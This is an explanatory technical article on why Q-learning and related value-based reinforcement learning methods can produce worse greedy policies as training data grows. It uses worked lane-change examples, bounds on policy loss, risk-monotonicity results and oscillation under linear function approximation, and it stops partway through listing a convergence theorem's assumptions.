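# Why more training data can make value-based reinforcement learning worse, and what this means for deployed policies

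## Q-learning, greedy policies and the meaning of monotonic improvement

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In value-based reinforcement learning, the agent estimates how good each available action is in its current situation and takes the action with the highest estimate. More data often improves these estimates, but a version of the agent with better estimates can still choose worse actions than the version before it.

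Suppose a self-driving car comes up behind a slow truck on a motorway. Under last week's policy, it passed the truck safely. Its engineers then trained it on more driving data, without rewriting the software or deleting any earlier data. This week, with the same truck and the same traffic, it stays behind and loses a few seconds. The extra training could also make the car less cautious. Where it waited last week for a faster vehicle approaching in the next lane, it might now pull out in front of that vehicle, which could kill someone.

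### States, rewards and Q-values

At each step the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*. For the car, the state might include its speed, the distance to the truck and the positions of vehicles in the next lane, and the action might be changing lane or staying. The agent then receives a reward *r* and enters a new state *s′*. The standard theory assumes that the probabilities of the reward and the new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy π is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state.

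The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ (gamma) per step:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as the same reward now; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 90%. The value of a state under a policy, V_π(s), is the expected return from starting in *s* and following π. The Q-value, Q_π(s, a), is the expected return from taking action *a* in *s* and following π afterwards. An agent that knew the Q-values of an optimal policy could act optimally without planning, by taking the action with the largest Q-value in its current state. The greedy policy applies the same rule to whatever estimates the agent has.

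Christopher Watkins proposed a way of learning the optimal Q-values in 1989, and Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, gave the method its full proof. The agent starts with arbitrary numbers in a table and corrects one entry after each step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_b Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a) ]

The term max_b Q(s′, b) is the highest current estimate among the actions *b* available in the new state. The target, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b), is a new estimate of the action's value, based on one observed reward and a guess about everything that comes after. The bracket is the target minus the old entry, and the step size α sets what fraction of that difference is added to the old entry. If the old entry for overtaking is 5, the target is 8 and α is 0.1, the new entry is 5.3.

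The guess in the target comes from the same table that the update is correcting. Using one's own estimates as training targets is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn after every step instead of waiting for the end of the journey, but it also lets an error in one entry spread to others.

### From a table to a deep Q-network

A table needs an entry for every pair of state and action, which is infeasible when the state is a camera image. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or network whose parameters all states share. The best-known example is the deep Q-network, or DQN. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (Regehr and Ayoub, 2021) lists DQN's superhuman play of Atari games among the achievements that rest on variants of Q-learning. DQN feeds the state into a neural network that outputs one Q-value per action, and training adjusts the network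 to shrink the gap between its output and the target.

DQN stores past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and samples its training batches from it at random. Consecutive moments on a road look much alike, so a network trained on them in order would keep fitting to the latest stretch. Random sampling breaks up that correlation and lets each transition be used in several updates. Many of the stored transitions come from older policies. Q-learning can still use them because it is what Singh et al. call an off-policy algorithm, meaning that it can update its values using actions other than those the agent executed.

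The second component is the target network, an older copy of the Q-network. It computes the max term in the target and is refreshed only periodically. Without it, raising the estimate for one state would tend to raise the estimates for the similar state that follows, so the target would move every time the network moved towards it.

DQN explores with the epsilon-greedy rule. The agent takes a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and the greedy action otherwise. An agent that never explored might underrate a good action early on and never try it again.

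Exploration can reduce the reward an agent collects during training, as a standard textbook exercise shows. An agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff, with a reward of −1 per step and −100 for a fall, after which it starts again. With ε at 0.1, Q-learning learns the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, but the agent's random steps sometimes take it over the cliff. Sarsa, a related on-policy method, builds its targets from the action the agent actually takes next, including random ones. It settles on a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training, although Q-learning has found the better greedy policy. Reward during training and the performance of the greedy policy are therefore different measures, and anyone who claims that an agent "got worse" should specify which of them fell.

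### The policy improvement theorem

The expectation that each policy should beat the last has a respectable source. Exact policy iteration is a procedure for problems small enough to compute in full. It alternates between two operations. Evaluation computes the true Q-values of the current policy π in every state. Improvement then builds a new policy π′ that is greedy with respect to those values. The policy improvement theorem guarantees the result:

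V_π′(s) ≥ V_π(s) in every state s

This is the strongest form of monotonic improvement. The theorem is still the usual starting point for teaching control, as in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). *CertRL* (2020) formalised it in Coq, a program that checks proofs.

The greedy policy π′ chooses the action with the highest Q-value in each state, so Q_π(s, π′(s)) ≥ V_π(s). This means that following the new policy for one step and then returning to the old one is at least as good as following the old one throughout. The same holds in the next state, so two steps of the new policy are at least as good as one, and by repetition the result extends to any number of steps n. The old policy's contribution after n steps is discounted by γⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows, so following the new policy forever is at least as good as following the old one. If the new policy is no better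 in any state, the old one was already optimal. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so the procedure reaches an optimal one after finitely many rounds.

The guarantee of improvement depends on the first inequality, which concerns the true Q-values of the current policy. Suppose the agent has only estimates, each wrong by at most δ. The action that looks best may then be worse than the old policy's action by up to 2δ, because one estimate can be too high by δ while the other is too low by δ. The new policy may take that loss at every step, and the discounted sum of the losses is at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 200δ when γ is 0.99. Reaching this bound requires the errors to favor the worse action in every state the agent visits. Still, the new policy is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as the old one, and it could be much worse.

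The action gap, the difference between the highest and second-highest true Q-values in a state, determines whether errors of size δ can change a single decision. If the gap exceeds 2δ, they cannot. If it is smaller, the choice depends on the direction of the errors, and more accurate estimates can make it worse. For example, if the estimates for two actions are too high by the same amount, they still rank the actions correctly. If new data then correct only the estimate for the better action, the total error halves, but the ranking may flip.

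### Convergence says where learning ends

Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning with a table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if rewards are bounded, the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. For each pair of state and action, the step sizes must add up to infinity so that learning never stalls, while their squares must add up to a finite number so that the noise averages out. A step size proportional to 1/n, where n counts the visits to that pair, meets this condition, but a constant step size does not. Regehr and Ayoub later gave a more elementary proof.

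The theorem describes behavior in the limit. If each state has a single best action, it implies that the greedy policy eventually becomes optimal and stays so, because the errors in the Q-values eventually fall below half the smallest action gap. It doesn't establish when this happens or guarantee anything about earlier policies. Watkins and Dayan themselves noted that early Q-values may not accurately reflect the policy they implicitly define.

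A policy can get worse during training even without noise or a neural network. Suppose an agent can either stop, which gives a reward of 1 immediately and ends the task, or continue, which gives no reward for two steps and 10 on the third. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 8.1. The table starts with 0.5 for continuing and zeros elsewhere, so the first greedy policy happens to be the right one. Each sweep then updates every entry once, using the previous sweep's values and, for simplicity, a step size of 1.

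| Sweeps done | Estimate for stopping | Estimate for going on | Greedy action | Its true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | go on | 8.1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | stop | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | stop | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 8.1 | go on | 8.1 |

Every update here applies the rule correctly to accurate data, but the return still falls from 8.1 to 1. This is because the distant reward affects the estimates one state further back per sweep, while the immediate reward affects them at once. Exact policy iteration would have avoided the dip by evaluating "go on" completely, finding its value of 8.1 and keeping it. Q-learning changes the greedy policy before the evaluation is finished, which is also why it needs little enough computation to run after every step.

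With function approximation, convergence is uncertain even in the limit. Watkins and Dayan prove their convergence theorem for a look-up table and report Watkins's earlier finding that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations. One possible result is policy oscillation, in which the learner switches endlessly between greedy policies. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, still lists assuming that tabular convergence carries over to neural networks as a practical pitfall for students.

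### Value-based, policy-gradient and actor-critic methods

A value-based method derives its policy entirely from the Q-values by choosing the action with the highest estimate, so a change of 0.01 in one estimate can turn "always overtake here" into "never overtake here". Policy-gradient methods store the policy as a function that outputs action probabilities, and adjust its parameters in the direction that seems to raise the return. A small step there might move the probability of overtaking from 0.60 to 0.61. Actor-critic methods combine the two approaches by using a critic's value estimates to adjust a separate policy, called the actor.

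Smoother updates do not by themselves restore the guarantee of monotonic improvement. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contains a proof of it for an idealised update scheme, but practical algorithms work from samples and approximate values. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026) review the field and conclude that the conditions behind such guarantees rarely hold in practice. In their experiments with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard actor-critic method, common selection rules could return a policy considerably worse than the best one visited during the run. Non-monotonic learning therefore also occurs outside Q-learning, but the abrupt changes that come from taking a maximum over action values are specific to value-based methods.

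### What counts as more data, and what counts as better

"More data" can mean that the engineers run more updates on the transitions they already have, which adds no new information about the road. Watkins and Dayan noted that an agent that replays its old experience without end computes the best actions for the sample it observed, which need not be the best actions in the real environment. If the sample contains three lucky overtakes and no unlucky ones, further training on it will fit the estimates to those lucky outcomes.

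It can also mean more interaction, where the car drives for another week and learns from what happens. This adds new information, but the current policy determines what that information is about. A car that has stopped overtaking gathers no more evidence about overtaking unless it explores. Each change of policy also changes the mix of states in the next batch, so the learner's own updates keep shifting the distribution it is fitting.

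The engineers may instead train afresh on a larger fixed dataset, for example ten million recorded kilometres, up from one million. The new policy has no influence on what the dataset contains. The result depends on what the extra nine million kilometres cover. If they come from cautious human drivers in light traffic, they may add almost nothing about narrow gaps. Applying a finding about one of these settings to the others requires a separate argument.

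"Better" also needs a careful definition. The action chosen in one state is the most visible thing that can fail to improve, as when the car stops overtaking the truck. But this may not matter. When two actions have nearly equal true values, the greedy choice can flip between them with almost no loss of expected return, so counting changed actions overstates the harm.

Policies are usually judged by average return, which Echevarrieta and colleagues define as the expected return over episodes that begin in randomly drawn starting states. An improvement in this average is weaker than the policy improvement theorem's guarantee, which holds in each state separately. For example, a new driving policy can raise the average by driving better on dry roads in daylight even if it drives worse in rain at night.

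Rare failures can also become more common while the average return improves. Suppose that, leaving collisions aside, the average return per trip rises from 9.0 under the old policy to 9.5 under the new one because the car overtakes more readily. A collision subtracts 1,000 from the return, and the collision rate rises from one in a million trips to one in 100,000. The average return still rises, from 8.999 to 9.49, even though collisions are ten times as common. Ordinary testing would probably miss the increase in collisions. Echevarrieta and colleagues estimate each policy's return from 500 episodes, which is ample for an average on their benchmarks, but 500 test trips with the new policy would have a 99.5% chance of including no collisions.

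## How a few observations can reverse a decision

A greedy policy chooses the action with the highest estimated value, however small its lead. If a car's estimate is 10 for staying in lane and 9.9999 for changing lane, the car stays. If one more observation raises the second estimate to 10.0001, the car changes lane every time it is in that state. The greedy choice is a discontinuous function of the Q-values, since at a tie an arbitrarily small change in one estimate can change the action.

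The highest estimate moves only from 10 to 10.0001, so an engineer who monitors the agent's estimate of its own performance would notice almost nothing. The true return can still jump, because it changes by the true difference between the two actions, which may be much larger than the difference between their estimates.

### Why frequent decisions make the action gap small

Many of these reversals are harmless. *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, 2011) explains why agents often perform almost optimally while their Q-values are still far from correct. Rough estimates still give the right choice when the action gap, the difference in value between the best two actions, is large, and the wrong choice loses little value when the gap is small. In Farahmand's example, a random walk along a chain of 500 states with γ at 0.95, the error in the Q-values shrank roughly like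 γᵏ over k rounds of updates, while the loss in performance shrank roughly like γ^(1.85k). After 50 rounds, γᵏ is about 8% and γ^(1.85k) is under 1%.

But the action gap measures the return lost by taking one wrong action and then acting optimally, so it depends on how long an action lasts. Suppose each second behind the truck reduces the car's return by 1 point. If the car decides once per second, staying now and changing lane at the next decision loses 1 point. If it decides ten times per second, the same choice delays the lane change by only a tenth of a second and loses 0.1 points. Deciding more often gives no reason to expect smaller errors in the estimates. If each estimate is wrong by up to 0.2, the car that decides once per second always chooses correctly, but the car that decides ten times per second may not.

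A tenth of a second later, the second car is in nearly the same state with nearly the same estimates, so it will probably make the same mistake. After a minute, it has lost 60 points through 600 decisions that each appeared to lose 0.1 points.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) gives a small example in which repeating a mistake loses more value than the action gap. An agent can eat cake for an immediate reward or abstain. Eating leads to a permanently bad state half the time, and the rewards are set so that eating once and then always abstaining reduces the expected return by a small amount ε compared with never eating. Eating at every opportunity reduces it by ε/(1 − γ/2), which is nearly twice as much when γ is close to 1. This is the worst policy available, and an estimate that is off by only ε can produce it.

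In another experiment, an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal one kilometre away. It made a decision every hundredth of a second, and a successful ride usually took at least 50,000 decisions, so each one contributed almost nothing to the outcome. The grid that stored the Q-values divided the angle to the goal into 36-degree cells, but a single step typically changed that angle by less than 0.2 degrees. With the standard update, the greedy policies at first circled the goal forever. An update that enlarges the action gap produced successful rides much earlier in training.

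### A lane change that crashes once in 1,000 trials

The next example leaves out repeated decisions, along with neural networks and bootstrapping. A car makes one choice and the episode ends. Staying in lane always returns 10. Changing lane returns 10.5 if it goes well and −1,000 if the car crashes, which happens on average once in 1,000 trials. The true mean return of changing lane is therefore

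0.999 × 10.5 + 0.001 × (−1,000) = 9.4895

or about 9.49. Staying is better by 0.51.

The learner doesn't know the crash rate. It receives a log of *n* independent trials of changing lane, takes the mean of their returns, and picks "change" if that mean is above 10. If the log contains *k* crashes, the mean is

10.5 − 1,010.5 × k/n

This exceeds 10 when *n* is greater than 2,021 × *k*. A clean lane change gains 0.5 over staying, while a crash loses 1,010, so one crash cancels the gains from 2,020 clean trials.

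In one such log, the early trials are all clean, so the mean return for "change" is exactly 10.5 and the learner wrongly picks it. The car crashes at trial 700, which lowers the mean to 9.06, and the learner correctly switches to "stay". More clean trials then slowly raise the mean, from 9.9998 at trial 2,020 to 10.0002 at trial 2,022, where the learner switches back to "change". An increase of 0.0005 in the estimate has reduced the learner's true return by 0.51.

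This could be one unlucky log, so the fairer comparison averages over all the logs the learner might have received. The number of crashes in *n* trials follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances of a wrong choice:

| Trials in the log | Picks "change" with at most | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected return of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 crashes | 90% | 9.54 |
| 1,000 | 0 crashes | 37% | 9.81 |
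| 2,020 | 0 crashes | 13% | 9.93 |
| 2,022 | 1 crash | 40% | 9.80 |
| 4,041 | 1 crash | 9% | 9.95 |
| 4,043 | 2 crashes | 23% | 9.88 |
| 10,000 | 4 crashes | 3% | 9.99 |

Two more observations triple the learner's chance of choosing wrongly, from 13% to about 40%. With or without them, logs with no crashes lead to "change" and nearly all logs with two or more crashes lead to "stay". The increase comes from logs with exactly one crash, which make up about 27% of the total and all switch from "stay", the right answer, to "change". The expected number of crashes per 10,000 decisions rises from 1.3 to 4. The learner needs roughly 1,500 further trials to bring its chance of error back to 13%.

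The chance of error still trends strongly downward and goes to zero as the log grows. The jumps are so sharp partly because every clean lane change returns exactly 10.5. If clean returns varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, logs with one crash would cross the threshold at slightly different times. The first jump would still occur, but it would spread over several dozen trials instead of two.

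Rare events with large penalties make the sample mean unreliable. The standard deviation of the return from changing lane is about 32, so after 2,022 trials the mean still has a standard error of 0.71, which is larger than the action gap of 0.51.

A learner that gives older trials less and less weight does much worse. Taking the mean of all trials is the same as using a step size of 1/n, which satisfies Watkins and Dayan's conditions for convergence. With a constant step size of 0.1, each new trial instead gets a tenth of the weight. A crash lowers the estimate from 10.5 to about −91, but 51 crash-free trials bring it back above 10. Runs of 51 trials are crash-free 95% of the time, so this learner picks "change" about 95% of the time, however long the log becomes.

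### When the agent gathers its own data

So far, the log has kept growing regardless of which actions the learner preferred. But a car that learns from its own driving collects data only on the results of the actions it takes.

Suppose this car is purely greedy and starts by changing lane. It has an 87% chance of crashing within its first 2,020 trials. If it does, its mean for changing lane falls below 10 and it stays in lane from then on. It no longer updates that mean, so it doesn't return to "change" at trial 2,022. Otherwise, it keeps changing lane until later crashes pull the mean below 10, which eventually happens with probability 1.

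Here the frozen estimate happens to support the right decision. If the crash rate were one in 10,000, changing lane would be worth 10.40 and would be the better action. Even so, 18% of purely greedy cars would crash within their first 2,020 trials and never change lane again. With a log of 10,000 trials at that crash rate, the learner from the previous example would choose wrongly only about 0.4% of the time. So a policy that has stopped changing may still be wrong, because the car may have stopped collecting the evidence that would correct it.

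With exploration, the reversals can happen again, but slowly. Under the epsilon-greedy rule with ε at 0.1, a car that prefers to stay still changes lane at about one decision in 20. In the earlier example with a crash rate of one in 1,000, a car that crashed at trial 700 needs 1,322 more crash-free lane changes before it prefers changing lane again, which would take about 26,000 decisions. The reversal could therefore happen long after the engineers have finished testing the car, without any unusual event to trigger it.

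### A bound on the loss from wrong Q-values

Errors in the Q-values can only do a limited amount of damage. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, built on an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. Suppose every estimate is within *e* of the optimal Q-value. Then in every state, the greedy policy's expected return falls short of the optimal policy's by at most

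2e/(1 − γ)

To see why, let L be the greedy policy's loss in the state where it loses most. As in the previous section, errors of this size can make the chosen action worse than the best one by at most 2e. The agent then moves to a new state, where the remaining loss is at most L and is discounted by γ. Therefore L ≤ 2e + γL, which rearranges to the bound L ≤ 2e/(1 − γ). This has the same form as the limit on a new policy's loss relative to the old one, but here the loss is relative to the best possible policy.

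When γ is 0.99, an error of 0.1 in each estimate permits a loss of up to 20. The bound also grows as the car makes decisions more often. If the discount is 0.99 per second and the car decides ten times per second, the discount per decision is about 0.999, and the bound rises from 200e to roughly 1,990e.

Singh and Yee acknowledge that nobody can compute *e* in practice, because that requires the optimal values the agent is trying to learn. However, *e* is at most d/(1 − γ), where *d* is the most that one more full update would change any estimate. This makes the bound 2d/(1 − γ)², or 20,000d when γ is 0.99. They also warn that a policy with a small loss may still be far from succeeding. If a goal worth 1 point is 100 steps away and γ is 0.9, reaching it is worth less than 0.00003 at the start, so a policy that never reaches the goal has almost no loss.

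The bound also overstates the loss in many problems, because a single badly estimated action anywhere sets *e*. Farahmand derived a tighter bound for problems with two actions where small gaps are rare. If the share of states with a gap below *t* shrinks at least as fast as t^ζ, the bound on the loss shrinks like e^(1+ζ). When ζ is 1, halving *e* divides the bound by four instead of two. Frequent decisions weaken this result because they push many gaps towards zero.

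### Can a learner be monotone in sample size?

The lane-change example is an instance of a wider problem in statistics. In *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity*, Loog, Viering and Mey (2019) asked whether one additional example can make a learner worse on average. A learner's risk is its expected loss on new data. The learner is monotone at sample size *n* if its risk, averaged over all the training sets it might receive, is no higher with *n* + 1 examples than with *n*. The definition permits any loss function, so it covers the lane-change learner if the loss is the negative of the return, and by this definition that learner is not monotone.

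Several textbook methods can also get worse with more training data. Loog and colleagues proved this for linear models without an intercept that minimise squared error, absolute error or the hinge loss, which is common in classification. For any sample size, there is a data distribution for which adding one more example makes the model worse on average.

One of their illustrations works the same way as the lane change. The task is to fit a line through the origin by minimising absolute error. Each data point is (1, 1) with probability 10% and (0.1, 1) otherwise. The fitted slope is always either 1, which fits the rare points exactly, or 10, which fits the common ones exactly. A slope of 1 has the lower risk, and the learner chooses it when at least 1/11 of the points are rare. One rare point is enough in a sample of 11, but a sample of 12 needs two, so the chance of choosing the better slope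 drops from 69% to 34%. A plot of risk against sample size therefore has a sawtooth shape.

Some learners are monotone, meaning that more data never makes them worse on average. One example is a rule that predicts the most common label among past examples with the same input, provided that every mistake counts equally. The lane-change learner doesn't have this guarantee because a single crash outweighs 2,020 clean trials.

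Standard learning theory gives upper bounds on risk that shrink as the sample size n grows, typically in proportion to 1/√n. Loog and colleagues explain that these bounds don't rule out a learner getting worse with more data, because its risk can rise and fall beneath them. A learner can have such a bound without being monotone, and vice versa.

One remedy is to make the learner switch choices less readily. *Making Learners (More) Monotone* (2019) proposed three procedures, but only the one that uses a hypothesis test was proven to improve performance monotonically with high probability. Mhammedi (2020), in *Risk-Monotonicity in Statistical Learning*, notes that this work applies only when every mistake counts equally, and extends the idea to any bounded loss, which includes the returns in the lane-change example once they are rescaled. Mhammedi's procedure wraps around an existing learner.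 Each time an example arrives, it compares the learner's new proposal with the current choice on the data so far, and switches only if the proposal is better by more than a margin. The margin allows for the difference between sample averages and true averages, and depends on the amount of data and how much the losses vary.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the risk then never rises once the sample passes a modest minimum size, where δ is a small number the user chooses. The wrapped learner's risk exceeds the best possible risk by at most three times as much as the original learner's does, plus a term that shrinks as data accumulate. If a wrapper of this kind started with "stay" on the lane-change log, it would keep that choice through the first few hundred clean trials, because they are too few to rule out a crash rate of one in 1,000. It would be just as slow to adopt lane changes that really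 were safe. The procedure can also take a lot of computation, since it may have to run the original learner once for every sample size up to *n*.

Loog and colleagues defined a property in which the risk never rises on average as data is added. Mhammedi proved a weaker form of it, which allows a small increase at each step that shrinks as the sample grows. An earlier version of the proof claimed the full property, but Olivier Bousquet and his collaborators found a mistake in it.

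In a 1996 textbook, Luc Devroye, László Györfi and Gábor Lugosi asked a related question, whether a monotone learner could also approach the lowest possible error rate on every problem. Vladimir Pestov proved in 2021 that one could for classification into two categories. *Monotone Learning* (Bousquet, Daniely and colleagues, 2022) went beyond two categories with a general method for making a learner monotone. Its bound on the resulting learner's error implies that a monotone learner exists for every class of problems that is learnable in the usual technical sense. Non-monotonic learning is therefore avoidable in principle, at least in classification.

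Pestov's and Bousquet and colleagues' results concern supervised learning, where each example has its correct label and the learner's predictions don't affect which examples come next. Mhammedi's wrapper also works on unlabelled data, but every observation must show how well each option would have done, and each option's expected loss must stay the same. The lane-change log meets both conditions, because staying always returns 10 and the crash rate is fixed. A car that learns from its own driving doesn't meet the first condition. Once it prefers to stay in lane, it records no new outcomes for changing lane, so the wrapper can't compare the two options on new data.

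## Why Q-learning with function approximation can oscillate or settle on a worse policy

A car that keeps trying every action in every state eventually corrects every wrong preference if it uses a Q-table, but with function approximation it may never do so, however much data it collects. States share parameters, so data from the roads the car uses also change its estimates for the roads it avoids, and the car compares the two sets of estimates when it picks an action. It can switch between policies forever or settle on the worst policy it can represent.

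### Two routes that share their estimates

Researchers have known about the switching since 1996, when Geoffrey Gordon observed that Sarsa with epsilon-greedy exploration can oscillate forever. In 2000, Daniela Pucci De Farias and Benjamin Van Roy showed that approximate value iteration, a planning method that fits values to bootstrapped targets, may have no fixed point. Dimitri Bertsekas argued in 2011 that oscillation affects a wide class of methods that evaluate a policy approximately and then act greedily. These results did not establish how good the policies in the cycle are. Young and Sutton studied this question on three small problems in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020).

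Each problem starts at a junction. The left route passes through B and then D, and the right route passes through C and then E. The approximator stores one number shared by B and E and another shared by C and D. This grouping, called state aggregation, is a simple form of linear function approximation. The right route always returns 2 and the left always 0. The problems differ only in where the rewards fall along each route.

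In the oscillating problem, the true values are 0 for B, 1 for D, 2 for C and 3 for E. An agent that drives left visits B and D and learns their values, 0 and 1. But C shares its estimate with D, so at the junction the agent compares 0 for the left with 1 for the right and switches to the right. It then visits C and E and learns their values, 2 and 3. B shares its estimate with E, so the agent now compares 3 for the left with 2 for the right and switches back. Each time, its estimates are correct for the route it has just driven and wrong for the other route.

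| Problem | True values of B, D, C, E | Left against right, after driving left | Left against right, after driving right | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0 against 1 | 3 against 2 | Switches forever |
| Two resting points | 0, −1, 2, −1 | 0 against −1 | −1 against 2 | Keeps the route it starts with |
| Worst case | 0, −1, 2, 3 | 0 against −1 | 3 against 2 | Always ends on the left |

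This version of the algorithm evaluates each policy completely, without noise or bootstrapping, so the failure can occur without either. Young and Sutton then ran ordinary Q-learning 30 times on each problem, with ε and the step size both set to 0.05, and got the same three outcomes. In the worst case, Q-learning at first moved towards the better route, but its performance then fell suddenly as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

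REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that learns from complete returns without a value function, avoids this problem. It can get stuck at a local optimum, but the best policy it can represent is always one where it can settle. In Young and Sutton's worst case, Q-learning moves away from the best policy even if it starts there.

### Greedy regions and points of attraction

The same behavior has a geometric description, which also covers larger problems. In linear function approximation, each Q-value is a weighted sum:

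Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θ

Here φ(s, a) is a fixed list of features, which are numbers that describe the state and action, and θ is the list of weights that the agent learns. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number scales every Q-value by that number and leaves their order unchanged. The weights that produce a particular greedy policy therefore form a cone with its tip at the origin. These cones are the greedy regions, and together they fill the parameter space. A problem with two states and two actions has at most four greedy regions.

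Inside one region the policy stays the same, so the mix of states and actions in its data stays the same too. Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Does DQN Learn?*, show that the expected update in the region of a policy π is proportional to

b_π − A_π θ

The vector b_π and the matrix A_π depend on how often π visits each state, which actions it takes there, and the rewards and next states that result. The update is zero at θ_π = A_π⁻¹ b_π, the policy's point of attraction. If A_π is positive definite, the weights move towards this point for as long as π remains the greedy policy.

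The weights may never reach their point of attraction, because it can lie in another policy's region. In Young and Sutton's oscillating problem, the boundary between the regions for "left" and "right" is the line where the two shared estimates are equal. Driving left pulls the estimate for B and E towards 0 and the estimate for C and D towards 1. That point is on the "right" side of the line, so the estimates cross the line on the way and the agent starts driving right. The new data then pull the estimates towards 3 and 2, a point on the "left" side, so they cross back.

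When a point of attraction lies inside its own region, weights that come close enough stay there. Whether the point lies inside depends on the features and the data that the policy produces, and need not be related to how good the policy is. The weights can therefore settle in a bad policy's region even if they would leave a good one's.

### When the parameters settle but the policy does not

The policy can oscillate without large swings in the parameters. Suppose a car has a single parameter θ and changes lane whenever θ is above zero. Data from changing lane push θ down, and data from staying push it up, both at a rate of 1. Starting from 0.3 with step sizes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, θ takes the values −0.7, −0.2, 0.13, −0.12, 0.08 and −0.08. It converges to zero, but the greedy action keeps switching.

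Mathematicians usually study such an algorithm by replacing its many small steps with a differential equation, which gives one direction of movement at each point. That approach fails at zero, where the available directions are up and down and neither lets θ stay. A differential inclusion instead allows a set of directions at each point:

- for θ above zero, the only allowed rate is −1
- for θ below zero, the only allowed rate is +1
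- at θ = 0, every rate from −1 to +1 is allowed.

The rate of change can now be 0 at θ = 0, so θ can rest there. This rate represents the average of rapid switching between the two pushes. With more parameters, the pushes from two neighbouring regions may cancel only in the direction across the boundary, and the parameters then slide along it. They stop where the pushes cancel completely. Gopalan and Thoppe call such a resting point a sliding-mode attractor and identify it as a cause of policy oscillation.

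*Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term "chattering" to mean that the parameters converge while the policy oscillates. It warns that the policies involved need not be good and that engineers often can't check how far those policies fall short of the optimum. Richard Sutton was more hopeful in 1999. He listed the problem among the field's open questions, but he described linear Sarsa as chattering near a good policy and thought this could be completely satisfactory in practice.

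Gordon's 1996 example shows how much return an agent can lose to chattering. The agent chooses between an upper path with a reward of 2 and a lower path with a reward of 1. Each path passes through an intermediate state before the reward, and the approximator stores a single value estimate for both intermediate states. This shared estimate is the bootstrapped target for both choices. It moves between 1 and 2 depending on how often the agent takes each path, and the estimates for both choices follow it. Gopalan and Thoppe conjecture that with shrinking step sizes, all three estimates converge to the same number while the policy may keep switching. The estimated gap between the actions would then be zero, although the true gap is 1, half the best possible return.

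In 2011, Paul Wagner offered another explanation, which he called overshooting. A greedy update replaces the whole policy at once, so it can skip a better policy that lies between the old policy and the new one. According to *Ensuring Monotonic Policy Improvement in Entropy-regularized Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Wagner found that this can happen even after the value functions have converged. If overshooting is the cause, smaller policy changes should help, which is the idea behind conservative policy iteration.

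Young and Sutton's experiments partly support Wagner. Young and Sutton also ran two actor-critic methods, which change action probabilities gradually. On the oscillating problem, both methods settled on a mixed policy that made the two routes look equally good. By their formulas, such a policy takes each route about half the time and returns 1 on average, compared with 2 for always driving right. On the worst-case problem, both methods ended on the left route, just as Q-learning did. Gradual changes can stop the switching, but they don't help when the wrong action consistently has the higher estimate.

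### Three runs from the same starting point

Gopalan and Thoppe tested whether DQN's standard components prevent these failures. They kept epsilon-greedy exploration, the replay buffer and the target network, but replaced the neural network with a linear function with two parameters. The problem has two states and two actions, with γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.05. The buffer holds 10 transitions, each batch contains 8, and the target network updates every 8 steps.

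The features are chosen so that the parameters (1, 0) give the optimal Q-values exactly. For example, the Q-value of action 2 in state 1 is 2.581θ₁ − 0.659θ₂, which equals the correct value of 2.581 at (1, 0). Any failure therefore can't be due to the approximator being unable to represent the optimal Q-values.

All three runs started from the same parameters, where the greedy policy was already optimal. One run returned to the optimal parameters. Another converged to a worse policy, and the third ended up switching between two worse policies.

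The transition probabilities, rewards and features in Gopalan and Thoppe's appendix explain why. They determine the true return of each greedy policy and the point towards which its data pull the parameters:

| Action in state 1, state 2 | Return from state 1 | Return from state 2 | Point of attraction | Greedy policy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 (optimal) | 2.58 | 1.91 | (1.00, 0.00) | 2, 1 |
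| 2, 2 | 0.39 | −0.55 | (0.23, −0.59) | 2, 2 |
| 1, 1 | −1.34 | −1.52 | (−0.61, −0.14) | 1, 2 |
| 1, 2 | −2.38 | −2.76 | (−1.18, 0.69) | 1, 1 |

The policy that always takes action 2 has its point of attraction in its own region, so a run that comes close stays there, even though the policy's return from state 1 is 2.19 below the optimum. The two policies that take action 1 in state 1, which are the worst of the four, each have their point of attraction in the other's region.

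The pushes from policies "1, 1" and "1, 2" cancel near (−1.07, 0.20), on the boundary between their regions. The push away from "1, 1" is about eight times as strong as the push away from "1, 2", so the parameters leave the region of "1, 1" much faster. In the idealised dynamics, the learner therefore makes roughly nine in ten of its updates under "1, 2", the worst policy available.

Which outcome a run reaches depends on chance. The step size at update *n* was 2/n, so the first few updates were large and could move a run out of the region where it started. Smaller early steps would probably keep more runs near the optimum, but runs that started elsewhere could still fall into the traps.

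### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Gopalan and Thoppe's main theorem covers linear Q-learning and Sarsa with epsilon-greedy exploration. It makes four assumptions:

- Under every epsilon-greedy policy, the agent can get from any state to any other and doesn't visit states in a fixed cycle.
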